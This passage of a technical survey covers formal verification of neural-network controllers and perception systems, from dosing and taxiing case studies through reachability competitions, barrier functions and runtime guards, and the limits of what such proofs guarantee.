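This formula, Ξ, states the same rule as Φ, but a road engineer who could check Φ would struggle to recognise the rule in Ξ. Vehicle derives Ξ from Φ automatically, and its developers have proved in Agda that this translation is sound. They haven't proved that the export to proof assistants is sound, and all their proofs assume that networks compute with real numbers.

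Agda confirms that the network file hasn't changed since Marabou verified it, then accepts the network lemma from Vehicle without rechecking it. If someone retrains the network, the Agda proof fails until Vehicle has verified the new version.

### A drug-dosing controller

The same approach works for a more realistic system. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a network that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations and fail to cure the infection at low ones. Every 12 hours, the network receives the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and chooses a dose. The researchers trained it on data from 50 simulated patients. It has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 units.

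The system property is that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit C, however long the treatment lasts. No verifier for single networks can prove this directly, because it involves unlimited time and the exponential curves by which the body absorbs and eliminates a drug. Sirman and colleagues looked for a simpler property of the network that would imply it. In their model, the concentration from one dose rises to a peak and then falls, and the height of the peak is proportional to the dose. They therefore require that

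for every concentration c from 0 to C, c + k · f(c) ≤ C,

where f(c) is the chosen dose and k is the peak rise per unit of dose. If the limit is 40 units and the current concentration is 30, the new dose may add at most 10 at its peak. The researchers allow the next dose only once the previous one has peaked. From then on, the contribution of all earlier doses can only fall, so the total stays below the limit until the next decision, when the same argument applies.

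The exponentials are all inside k:

k = kₐ/(V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt*) − e^(−kₐt*)), with t* = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ).

Here kₐ and kₑ are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug, V is the volume through which the drug spreads, and t* is the time of the peak. For a given patient these are constants, so the condition is linear in the network's output, as Marabou requires. Vehicle can't compute exponentials, so the researchers supply upper and lower estimates and leave the proof assistant to check them.

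Marabou created a further difficulty. To prove that a value never exceeds C, a verifier looks for a value greater than C, but Marabou can search only for values of at least C. The researchers therefore had to require a total strictly below C. That is impossible when the concentration is already exactly C, even with a dose of zero, so they split the requirement and ended up with three properties:

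- **safeFar:** if c is at most 99 per cent of C, then c + k · dose < C.
- **safeNear:** if c is between 99 and 100 per cent of C, the dose is below a tiny amount that the proof treats as zero.
- **nonNeg:** the dose is greater than zero.

These properties must hold for every patient aged 18 to 89 who weighs 50 to 100 kilograms, with any temperature from 36.5 to 40 °C and a white blood cell count in a similarly wide range. The researchers added a small constant to the network's output to satisfy nonNeg, so the verifier's limitation led them to change the network as well as the specification. Because of this limitation, the program around the network must also give no drug when the dose is below the tiny threshold.

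Sirman and colleagues report that a network can meet this specification. They also proved in the proof assistant Rocq that the properties imply safety over unlimited time. Their work is the first to use Vehicle for every step from a network to a system proof. But their proof uses the result from Vehicle and Marabou as an axiom, so a bug in either tool could invalidate the conclusion.

The written theorem is also narrower than its description, because it counts only the doses that the network gives and not any drug already in the blood when treatment starts. The same reasoning would probably cover that drug too, provided its level is already falling. The model also assumes that patients swallow the drug, whereas hospitals treat severe infections by giving vancomycin into a vein. The researchers did not evaluate how well the network treats patients, and none of the three properties requires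 effective treatment, so a network that always gave almost no drug would satisfy all three.

### Does expressiveness cost soundness?

A verifier can be sound for any specification language, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. But a more expressive language makes completeness harder to achieve and increases computing time, and results collected by Bollig show how these effects grow.

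| What the query asks | Networks | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an input within a set of linear limits on inputs and outputs? | no activation functions | solvable in polynomial time |
| Are there inputs that satisfy a combination of linear conditions? | one or more ReLU networks | NP-complete |
| Any mix of "for every" and "there is", with linear conditions | ReLU networks | decidable |
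| The same mix | networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic ReLU | equivalent to an open problem |
| Is there an input sequence, of any length, that reaches a given score? | recurrent networks | undecidable |

A question is "decidable" if some program always reaches the right answer eventually, though it may take too long to be practical. For ReLU networks, one such method translates the formula into an automaton that reads the binary digits of real numbers. This method can answer the valve question in principle, but the automaton can become enormous as the formula grows.

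Verifying hyperproperties of ReLU networks is in the same complexity class as verifying the simple properties that verifiers already handle. The extra computation for a second run is a larger problem. Two copies of an ACAS Xu network have 600 ReLUs, so the number of on-off patterns rises from 2³⁰⁰ to 2⁶⁰⁰. The "equal-to" declaration matters because sharing bounds between the copies can reduce the work.

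If a language allows every mix of quantifiers and networks may use all the activation functions in the fourth row, including curved ones, deciding its formulas is equivalent to a problem that Alfred Tarski posed about real numbers and the exponential function. Bollig lists that problem as open, so nobody knows whether a sound and complete verifier for such a language could exist.

No verifier can be both sound and complete for recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, when the property covers input sequences of unlimited length. These networks can simulate probabilistic automata, simple random machines for which mathematicians had already proved the same verification question undecidable. Engineers can still set a maximum length and unroll the network into an ordinary feedforward one, or use a sound verifier that sometimes returns "unknown".

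These limits concern real numbers and unlimited sequences. A deployed network with a fixed number of 32-bit inputs has finitely many possible inputs, so a computer could in theory settle any question about them by trying them all. This is impractical even with five inputs, which have up to 2¹⁶⁰ (about 10⁴⁸) combinations.

Expressiveness can still threaten soundness indirectly. Each new feature needs new code, which may contain bugs, and an author who declares numbers "real" gives up a guarantee about the running network to use existing tools. Developers can limit both risks by using proof certificates and making verifiers reject queries they don't support.

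Premise 4 holds for many controllers and predictors that work with measured quantities, as long as the rule combines linear conditions or, as with the antibiotic, someone can find a linear condition that implies it. Comparisons between runs now have a standard notation too. The premise fails for recognising a runway or a person on the track. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that Vehicle is hard to apply to computer vision because nobody has been able to define the criteria it would need to express.

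## Whether the stated property amounts to safety

Premise 5 is that a component with the stated property behaves safely. A verifier can't test this premise, because it only checks the network against the property an engineer has written. If that property is wrong or too weak, even a sound proof does not show that the component is safe.

### Tasks that come with a rule

Suppose a network controls the relief valve on a gas pipe. An engineer can require the valve to open fully whenever the pressure exceeds 8 bar, and colleagues can check that limit against the strength of the pipe. Collision advice is similar, because whether two aircraft will meet follows from their positions and speeds. When such rules are wrong, it is usually because they require too little. Property 3 of ACAS Xu allows a turn in the wrong direction, and the rules for the antibiotic controller allow a network that gives hardly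 any of the drug. But experts can find these gaps by asking what else the rule would allow.

Occasionally a specification determines the correct output for every input. In *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote the weights of 15 small networks from plain-language task descriptions, without training data. The researchers proved that 12 of the networks are exact on every input in a stated domain when run in their 32-bit arithmetic. One of the 12 gives the day of the week for a date. The language model had written one of its constants as 4 instead of 5, so every answer was a day off until the researchers corrected it. The corrected network is right for every date from 1600 to 2399, but outside that range it may return a wrong weekday without warning.

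Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that an ordinary program is simpler than a network for a stand-alone rule. A network is still worthwhile when it replaces a slow calculation, such as optimal power flow, or a large lookup table, such as those in ACAS Xu.

### What local robustness leaves out

No such rule exists for networks that interpret images, so researchers usually verify local robustness around labelled photographs instead. This is a reasonable requirement, because a change too faint for people to notice shouldn't make a network mistake a pedestrian for empty road. A network that fails the test has a real fault, but it can pass and still be dangerous.

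Local robustness does not amount to safety, partly because it compares the network's answers with its own answer to the original photograph. If the network misses a pedestrian in that photograph, the proof shows that it also misses her in every nearby version. A network that reported an empty road for every image would be perfectly robust. Researchers can avoid this by counting only photographs that the network classifies correctly, but someone must first label each photograph.

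The proofs also cover almost no new photographs. A proof might cover every version of a greyscale picture in which each pixel value changes by up to 8 steps on a 256-value scale, but two frames taken a second apart from a moving train will differ by more than that at some pixel.

Pixel distance is also a poor measure of how much a scene has changed. If a light haze blends every pixel 10 per cent of the way towards a pale grey of 200, a black pixel rises from 0 to 20, which exceeds a limit of 8 steps. If a small camera movement shifts the image by one pixel, a pixel on the edge between a black coat and a white wall can change by 255. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, criticises robustness research for concentrating on small pixel distances when practical disturbances come from rain, fog and physical changes to the scene.

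Allowing larger changes doesn't solve this. A distant pedestrian may fill only a few pixels, so a large enough region around the photograph includes pictures in which she has disappeared. The right answer for those pictures is different, so even a perfect network would violate the property.

For haze, an engineer can do better by describing the change itself:

x(t) = (1 − t)x* + 200t, with t between 0 and 0.3,

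where x* is the original photograph and t is the amount of haze. The formula is linear in t, so a verifier can treat it as an extra layer in front of the network and prove that no amount of haze up to 30 per cent changes the answer. Real fog, however, hides distant objects more than near ones, so an accurate formula would need the distance to whatever each pixel shows. Skid marks and reflections on a wet runway are harder still to put into a formula.

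### Describing the images a camera can produce

If a camera's view depends only on its position, its direction and the light, its images form a surface with a few dimensions, however many pixels each image has. Machine learning researchers call this surface the data manifold. "The input lies on the data manifold" would be an ideal precondition for a guarantee, but nobody has a formula for the manifold of real camera images, so engineers have to approximate it from examples.

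The simplest approximation is the set of small regions around known photographs. This assumes that every image in a region should have the same label as the photograph at its centre, and that the photographs are close enough together to leave no gaps. The second assumption quickly becomes unrealistic as the number of independent factors grows. Covering two factors at 100 settings each takes 10,000 photographs, and covering five takes ten billion.

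Another approach is to train a second network, a generator, that turns a few physical quantities into an image. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Sydney Katz, not Guy Katz of *Reluplex*, with Corso and colleagues, 2021) applies this to an aircraft taxiing along a runway. A network uses pictures from a camera on the wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and how far its heading is off. A simple formula turns these two estimates into a steering angle.

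The researchers took 10,000 pictures from a flight simulator and trained a generator to produce a matching picture for any position and heading. Two further inputs, called latent variables, account for other differences between pictures, such as whether a painted dash is in view. Connecting the generator to the steering network gives a combined network with 4 inputs instead of 128 pixels, which let the researchers state the property in metres and degrees. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from most starting positions, the exceptions being those near the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards.

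The proof holds for every picture the generator can produce. For it to carry over to the aircraft, the generator must be able to produce every picture the camera might take, and there are several ways this can fail:

- **The examples may be too narrow.** All the training pictures came from a 200-metre stretch of one simulated runway. The researchers left other weather and times of day to future work.
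- **The generator may omit part of what it saw.** One version produced only views from between the painted dashes, a common training failure called mode collapse. A proof based on it would have been sound but would have said nothing about much of the runway.
- **The match is only approximate.** Sydney Katz and colleagues measured the distance from each training picture to the nearest one the generator could make, because exact matches were unlikely. Strictly speaking, the proof may therefore cover none of the original pictures. The measure also relies on pixel distance and can't reveal conditions missing from the training data.

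The pictures were also very simple. The earlier team reduced colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels to make verification feasible, according to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024).

Cai, Fan and Bak also introduced a harder problem, in which a car must brake for an obstacle seen through a simulated camera. Their verifier left 38 per cent of the starting distances and speeds undecided. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, left none undecided. They proved 6,536 of 10,000 small ranges of distance and speed safe and found a crash in each of the other 3,464. No controller could have prevented most of these crashes. Even with the strongest braking in the model, a car at 30 metres per second needs about 57 metres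 to stop, so hitting the obstacle is unavoidable from nearly a third of the starting points.

But the generator behind this complete result imitated the camera poorly. Its pictures scored 0.449 for structural similarity to the simulator's, where 1 means identical. Akinwande and colleagues built a better generator whose latent variables are physical quantities such as lighting, so an engineer can tell which conditions a proof covers. The greyscale version scored 0.713 and the colour version 0.823. With the colour version, they have so far settled just over 80 per cent of the cases.

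To get that far, the researchers replaced the benchmark's perception network with a simpler one. The replacement misjudged distances by 0.38 metres on average, compared with 0.17 for a network of the original design and size. But in about ten hours on a graphics processor, the verifier proved 120 cases safe with the replacement and only 10 with the more accurate network. The researchers acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their generator to a real camera.

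### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar approach for AI systems in general. Clark Barrett, who worked on Reluplex and the braking study, is a co-author. The approach requires a world model, which describes mathematically how a system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in that model or puts an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

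Safety depends on outcomes, but without a world model, a specification can only relate a network's inputs to its outputs. For an aircraft collision-avoidance network, such a specification can require a turn when an intruding aircraft is straight ahead, but it can't require that the two aircraft miss each other.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models, specifications and verifiers by how much safety each would provide. For world models, level 0 means having none, level 1 is a trained black-box simulator, level 4 is a model proved consistent with the laws of physics, and level 5, the highest, is a specification that holds in every possible world. Specifications go up to level 7, a complete account of what people want. Verifiers go up to level 10, with strong guarantees starting at level 8. A sound local robustness proof would have a level 9 verifier and a specification at about level 3,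 but its world model would be at level 0. The taxiing study has hand-written equations for the aircraft's motion, but its image generator is closest to a level 1 world model.

Critics doubt that anyone can model the physical world well enough to prove a system safe. They argue that proofs concern symbols, and that engineers who use formal methods today make much narrower claims. NASA's engineers formally checked part of the computer system that guided the Perseverance rover to the surface of Mars, but nobody proved that the rover would land safely. Some proposed uses are far more ambitious, such as proving that a DNA synthesiser will not make anything harmful, which would require a predictive model of human biology that doesn't exist. Even a perfect model would need accurate data about the current state of what it describes, and an inspector would still have to confirm that the physical machine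 matches the one in the proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a property proved over n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

The bound is valid but weakens quickly. The braking controller acts 20 times a second, or 10,000 times in just over eight minutes. After that time, the bound is 99 per cent if ε is one in a million, but 37 per cent if ε is one in ten thousand. Engineers would also have to estimate ε from data, so the strength of the guarantee would depend on measurement.

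Nobody can predict people accurately, so one proposal is to list a set of possible behaviours and prove the property for all of them. For example, a model of a level crossing could let a pedestrian move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. The proof would not depend on predicting what she will do, but it would not cover someone who runs faster.

The most general reply to critics is that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write models down, but it also means that the guarantee is conditional on those beliefs. The critics' case is strongest for biology and society, and weaker for much of critical infrastructure, where engineers already rely on tested equations for trains, pipes and power lines. Cameras are an exception, because no comparable equations predict every image they may record.

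### Do researchers state their assumptions?

*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) examines how well researchers make such beliefs explicit. It reviews 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. Of these, 43 are about verification, 36 about control and 25 about checks during operation. The review extracts 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions behind them. It treats an assumption as the link between the model and the real system, so if the model has a property and the assumption holds, the real system has the corresponding property.

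An assumption could receive several labels, and the reviewers assigned 637 in total:

| Type of assumption | Examples | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | the chosen equations describe the system well enough | 53.8% |
| External constraints | limits on the surroundings, human behaviour or faults | 19.0% |
| Physical | starting conditions, timing, limits of motors and brakes | 18.7% |
| Sensing and perception | sensor noise, reliability of object detection | 8.5% |

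Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, with 27 per cent of the guarantee labels, but perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind guarantees about performance or feasibility. Researchers seldom stated assumptions about the neural networks themselves and usually treated a network as just another part of the model. Many safety guarantees held only for particular starting conditions.

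These shares don't show how many guarantees are unsafe. The reviewers left out research on security, scheduling and human interaction. Also, a proof about a controller that receives exact speeds and positions in its model needs no assumption about cameras. But anyone who connects that controller to a camera needs such an assumption, and the original proof may not mention it. Li and colleagues recommend that researchers describe and test their assumptions about sensing and perception.

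### Is there a specification to find?

Even with a perfect model of the world, engineers would need to know what to require of the system. In *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025), Mike Dodds of Galois, a formal methods company, argues that for most systems no precise and coherent specification can be written. Formal verification's successes have been with compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels, which he considers unusually easy to specify. When he asked clients whether their specifications should allow a particular behaviour, they often hadn't thought about it.

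His main example is the PDF file format, which has a published standard and many implementations. Programs that read PDFs try to repair faulty files, each slightly differently. In one large collection, Galois could not classify most files as clearly good or bad. The company spent several years on a formal specification, but the result matched neither how existing programs behave nor what people agree they should do.

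"Pedestrian" is similarly vague. Engineers would have to decide whether it covers a cyclist pushing a bicycle, a child behind a hedge and a life-size figure on a poster. Verification requires a definition that settles such cases, although people at a railway crossing handle them without one.

Dodds still recommends partial specifications that are useful straight away, as tests are. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* (2026) describes a range of these, from single examples through general properties to rules built into a program's types. One of its examples tests a sorting function on thousands of random lists by checking that no item in the output is smaller than the one before it. The check is useful, but a function that always returned an empty list would pass. An engineer would also have to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

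Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend limited specifications, and conservative ones that rule out some safe behaviour in order to exclude everything unsafe. For example, a crossing could keep its barriers down whenever its sensors disagree. They also expect AI to help by suggesting specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two versions differ. Suppose one draft opens the relief valve whenever the pressure exceeds 8 bar, while another waits until the pressure has stayed above 8 bar for a full second. An AI system could point out that the drafts differ on a half-second surge and ask the engineer what should happen. This would help with the situations that Dodds's clients had overlooked, but the engineer would still have to know what the valve should do.

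Programmers have begun to work in this way. The software engineer Marc Brooker (2025) describes specification as a continuing conversation that language models can now join. Brooker (2026) adds that teams shouldn't try to write the whole specification in advance and people still have to settle conflicts between requirements. Haskell for all's *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026) disputes the idea that a specification precise enough to generate a program would be simpler than the program. These arguments come from experience with ordinary software, where a team can correct a poor requirement after release, which may not be possible for a railway or a power grid.

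Dodds also predicted that if AI made proofs easy to produce, engineers would quickly verify the systems that have clear specifications and then get stuck. The results of Bhattacharjee and colleagues fit the first half of that prediction. They used a program to generate 30 new specifications, including check-digit schemes and calendars, and had Claude Opus 5.5 write a network for each. They certified 25 of the first attempts as exact. But the correct answers were already settled in those specifications, so the experiment doesn't show that AI can work out what a safe perception network should do.

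Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a better approach for perception, which is to specify the behaviour of the whole system. Engineers may be unable to define a correct detection of a pedestrian, but they can require that the car never hit one. The taxiing study takes this approach. Its property is that the aircraft stays within 10 metres of the centre line, so nobody had to define a picture of a runway. Premise 5 is much easier to defend for a property like that than for local robustness. But the proof depends on how well the generator imitates the camera, which researchers can so far measure only on sample images.

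## From a safe component to a safe system over time

The taxiing study covered an aircraft's whole path along a runway, whereas most verifiers check one output at a time. Premise 6, that a component's safety carries over to the whole system, can be false even when the component meets its specification.

### The closed loop

A controller and the physical process it controls form a closed loop. The controller reads the state of the process and sends a command, which changes the state the controller reads next. Digital controllers usually read the state at fixed intervals and hold each command until they send the next.

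Suppose a neural network controls the valve that fills a water tank. The level x must stay above 2 metres, so that the pumps don't draw in air, and below 8 metres, so that the tank doesn't overflow. The inflow raises the level by u metres per hour. The network chooses u, but the valve clips it to between 0 and 2. Consumption lowers the level by w metres per hour, where w can be anything from 0.5 to 1.5. The level therefore changes at the rate

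dx/dt = u − w.

An engineer might require the network to close the valve whenever the level is above 7.5 metres, and a verifier might prove that it always does. But if the network takes a reading only once an hour, it could read 7.4 metres and leave the valve fully open. The tank could then overflow 24 minutes later, even though the network obeyed the rule at every reading.

To rule this out, a proof has to cover the tank as well as the network. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) points out that a proof also needs a model of the environment. For the tank, that model consists mainly of the limits on consumption.

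### Reachable sets

One way to prove a closed loop safe is to compute, for each step, a set that contains every state the system could be in. If none of these reachable sets includes an unsafe state, the system is safe for the period they cover.

The difficulty is that errors accumulate. Suppose the level is between 4.8 and 5.2 metres, consumption is exactly 1, and the network takes a reading every six minutes, or 0.1 hours. Near 5 metres, it computes u = 6 − x. The next level is then

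x + 0.1(6 − x − 1) = 0.9x + 0.5,

which lies between 4.82 and 5.18, so the network has brought the level closer to 5.

A crude analysis would bound the network's output separately from the level. Since u lies between 0.8 and 1.2, the computed level could move by 0.02 in either direction, which gives a range of 4.78 to 5.22. The true range shrinks by a tenth at each step, while the computed range grows by a tenth. After an hour, the true range is 4.93 to 5.07, but the computed one is 4.48 to 5.52. The computed range is too wide because the analysis omits, at every step, the fact that the network reduces the inflow when the level is high.

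Better tools track how the command depends on the state. CROWN-Reach, for example, computes linear bounds on the network using the methods behind α,β-CROWN and combines them with Taylor models, which are polynomials with an added error range. For the tank, this would give the exact answer. When the physics is nonlinear, some error remains at each step, and the tools often have to split the starting states into many small boxes and analyze each separately.

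### Results from the 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition for tools that verify systems with continuous motion. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for neural-network controllers. The four tools that took part were CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. The table shows the best result any of them achieved on each of the twelve benchmarks.

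| System | State variables | Time covered | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s | proved |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 5–20 s | proved for all three controllers |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 10 s | proved |
| Vertical collision avoidance | 3, plus the last advisory | 10 s | some cases proved, others violated |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s | proved |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 0.4–1 s | proved for one controller, violated by the other |
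| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | violated |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 3 s | proved |
| Quadrotor drone | 12 | 5 s | proved |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | unsolved |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle | 4 | 6 s | proved for both controllers |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 10 s | proved only for a smaller set of starting states |

For ten benchmarks, at least one tool settled every case, though the tools simplified the collision avoidance problem by fixing how the pilot responds. For balancing a pole on a cart, CORA's proof covers 40 per cent of the original range in each of four dimensions, which is under 3 per cent of the starting states by volume. This controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a proof must cover 500 steps. For the spacecraft, simulations looked stable, but CORA's reachable set grew too large to be useful. The safety limit is also curved, because the permitted speed depends on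 the distance to the other craft.

The networks have at most five hidden layers and a thousand neurons, far smaller than many networks that verifiers can analyze in isolation. No controller has more than 12 inputs. The proofs cover seconds of operation. The list of solved problems has hardly changed since 2025, although JuliaReach has become much faster.

The collision avoidance results show that a safety guarantee can depend on what surrounds the networks, in this case how the pilot responds. An aircraft is descending at 22.5 feet per second towards another about 130 feet below it. If the pilot always responds with the middle acceleration from the permitted range, the tools prove that the aircraft stay at least 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. If the networks are the same but the pilot always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest, the tools do not prove this.

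Whether a network controls a system correctly can also depend on how often it acts. Three tools proved that a network controls the single pendulum correctly when it acts every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, can only analyze controllers that act continuously, and the same network would fail if it acted continuously. An engineer who changed the sampling rate after certification would therefore need a new proof.

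Training can make a proof easier, as it can for image classifiers. The robot benchmark has two controllers of the same size, one trained in the ordinary way on single states and one trained on whole sets of states. CORA verified the first in 412 seconds and the second in about 2 seconds.

### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

A reachable set computed for ten seconds can't rule out an accident after that. But in the tank example, the exact range after one step, 4.82 to 5.18, lies inside the starting range of 4.8 to 5.2, so the same reasoning applies to every later step. A range that the system can't leave is called an invariant, and it gives a guarantee for unlimited time. The earlier proofs for the car in a crosswind and the antibiotic controller also relied on invariants.

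A barrier function is a way to prove an invariant without computing where the system goes. It assigns a number B(x) to every state x so that

1. B(x) ≤ 0 in every starting state,
2. B(x) > 0 in every unsafe state, and
3. dB/dt < 0 whenever B(x) = 0, for every disturbance in the model.

To reach an unsafe state, the system would have to cross from B ≤ 0 to B > 0. Condition 3 makes this impossible, because B is always falling at the boundary.

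Suppose the tank starts with a level between 3 and 7 metres. A suitable barrier function is

B(x) = (x − 5)² − 4,

which is zero at 3 and 7 metres and positive at all unsafe levels. Its rate of change is

dB/dt = 2(x − 5)(u − w).

At 7 metres this equals 4(u − w), which is negative if the inflow is less than consumption. Consumption may be as low as 0.5, so the network must set the inflow below 0.5. At 3 metres the signs reverse, and the network must set the inflow above 1.5. If the network acts continuously, a verifier has to check it only at these two levels.

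If the network computes 6 − x everywhere, its output is −1 at 7 metres and 3 at 3 metres. The valve clips these to 0 and 2, and both conditions hold. Now suppose consumption could rise to 2.5. An analyst whose proof ignored the clipping would conclude that an inflow of 3 is enough at the lower boundary. But the valve can supply only 2, so the level would keep falling whatever the network's output.

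If the network takes a reading every six minutes, checking two levels is no longer enough. The level can move by up to 0.15 metres between readings, so the inflow must be below 0.5 at every level from 6.85 to 7 metres and above 1.5 at every level from 3 to 3.15. These are linear conditions on ranges of inputs, which ordinary verifiers can check.

A Lyapunov function proves that a system settles at a target. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it falls whenever the system is away from the target. If consumption is exactly 1 and the network acts continuously, V(x) = (x − 5)² works for the tank, with

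dV/dt = 2(x − 5)(u − 1).

The inflow is less than 1 when the level is above 5 metres and more than 1 when it is below, so V falls in both cases and the level approaches 5. If consumption varies between 0.5 and 1.5, the level can settle anywhere between 4.5 and 5.5. The Lyapunov proof then fails, but the barrier proof still holds.

A suitable function is much harder to find for a system with many variables. Researchers often train a second network to serve as the barrier or Lyapunov function, which they must then verify too. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) note in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that nobody had done this in continuous time for anything beyond simple linear controllers. Verifiers have since improved at this task. Kaulen and colleagues report that a new technique in α,β-CROWN cut the running time for neural Lyapunov functions by more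 than half.

### Proving a control rule first

Engineers have already proved control rules safe for some systems, including cruise control and aircraft collision avoidance. Teuber and colleagues reuse these proofs. They start from an abstract rule, called a control envelope, that defines which actions are allowed in each state, usually more than one. Once someone has proved that every controller within the envelope is safe, the verifier only has to show that the network stays within it.

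The proof of the envelope uses differential dynamic logic, a language for systems that combine decisions with continuous motion. For a car following another, the claim has the form

start → [(control; motion)*] gap > 0.

The star stands for any number of repetitions, and the square brackets mean that the condition on the right holds after every possible run. The claim therefore covers journeys of any length. Engineers prove it with the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

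Suppose the car is closing a gap of p metres at v metres per second. It can brake at B metres per second squared, and its controller makes a decision at least every T seconds. Braking at full strength is always allowed. If the car is still closing the gap after T seconds, the controller may choose an acceleration a only if

vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2B) < p.

The first two terms give the distance the car gains on the one in front before the next decision, and the third gives the distance it gains while braking afterwards. With v = 10, B = 5 and T = 1, the car needs a gap of more than 20 metres to hold its speed and more than 25.4 metres to accelerate at 2. At 22 metres, a network would be within the envelope if it held the car's speed but not if it accelerated at 2.

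This condition contains a squared term, but most verifiers accept only linear conditions. The researchers' tool, N3V, therefore encloses each curve between straight pieces and passes the resulting linear problems to nnenum, one of the verifiers from VNN-COMP. The network is linear within each region of possible counterexamples that nnenum finds, so an SMT solver can check exactly whether any of these counterexamples is real. In exact arithmetic, the method is sound and complete for ReLU networks.

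The main case study is a set of networks for vertical collision avoidance, each with 270 ReLUs. Teuber and colleagues considered intruders in level flight at any height up to 8,000 feet above or below the aircraft, between 6 and 40 seconds before a possible collision. They verified one network for each previous advisory except "clear of conflict":

| Previous advisory | Result | Hours | Counterexample regions |
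|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | proved | 0.35 | none |
| Do not descend | proved | 0.28 | none |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

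In one counterexample, a network's advice to the pilot changed from climbing to descending, and six seconds later the two aircraft came dangerously close. For the unsafe networks, N3V maps every region in which this can happen. An engineer could use that map to retrain the network or design a fallback.

Even the two positive results hold only when the aircraft starts in a state from which the envelope guarantees safety. They also leave out cases in which the network outputs "clear of conflict", the mistake that Property 3 of ACAS Xu is meant to rule out. When the researchers allowed intruders to climb or descend, they found counterexamples for these two networks as well.

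In another case study, a network steered an airship through gusts. It performed very well on average, but the verifier showed that it was unsafe in large parts of the state space because certain unlikely gusts could make it fail. Ordinary testing had not revealed this.

The method needs a proved envelope, and producing one can take human effort. In the theorem-proving category of the 2026 ARCH competition, summarized in EasyChair's *ARCH26*, provers work fully automatically, with hints, or by checking a proof that someone has already scripted. Teuber and colleagues name a different bottleneck for further case studies, the scarcity of neural controllers that are safe over unlimited time.

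Premise 6 is therefore provable for small controllers of processes with reliable equations. Engineers can prove it over a few seconds with reachable sets, or for unlimited time if they can find a suitable invariant. For large networks, or systems that nobody can model well, they need another approach.

### Guarding an unproved network

The condition for the following car can also be checked while the car is moving. A small program, called a runtime guard, tests whether each command is within the envelope before it takes effect, and brakes if it isn't. Many engineers would rather formally verify the guard than the network. The network can then be any size, and errors in its training, number format or file conversion can't cause an unsafe command to take effect. Idaho National Laboratory's *Grounded Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence for National Security (GRAINS) Workshop Breakout Questions*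 (2026) expresses a similar hope that formal methods could provide "guaranteed boundaries" for AI in critical infrastructure.

A guard needs a fallback, a simple controller that engineers can verify by conventional means. Let S be the set of states from which the fallback can keep the system safe. The switching condition is then

allow the command u only if every state the system could reach before the next check is in S.

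If the system starts in S, it stays safe whatever the network does. Either the command passes, and the system is still in S at the next check, or the fallback takes over from a state it can handle.

For the water tank, the fallback against overflow is to close the valve. Suppose the valve takes 12 minutes to close, the guard checks the level every 6 minutes, and the sensor can be off by 5 centimetres. With the valve fully open and consumption at its lowest, the level rises by 1.5 metres per hour. The guard therefore has to allow for

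- 0.30 metres while the valve closes,
- 0.15 metres before the next check, and
- 0.05 metres of sensor error.

It must start closing a fully open valve once the reading exceeds 7.5 metres. The network therefore cannot use half a metre of the tank. A faster valve or a better sensor would make some of that space usable.

The guard depends on correct sensing. If the gauge sticks at 6 metres, the guard will approve every command while the tank overflows, so engineers would normally give the guard its own gauge. Independent sensing is harder to provide for a car that has to avoid pedestrians. A guard can compute the braking distance exactly, but it also needs the pedestrian's position. If a neural network supplies that position, the guard relies on the same kind of component it was meant to protect against.

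The fallback also has to bring the system to a safe state in time. A train or car can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight can't, and a chemical reactor may continue to heat up after its supply is cut off. Even for the tank, closing the valve is safe only when the level is high. When the level is low, the fallback has to open the valve, and if the gauge has failed, the guard can't determine which to do.

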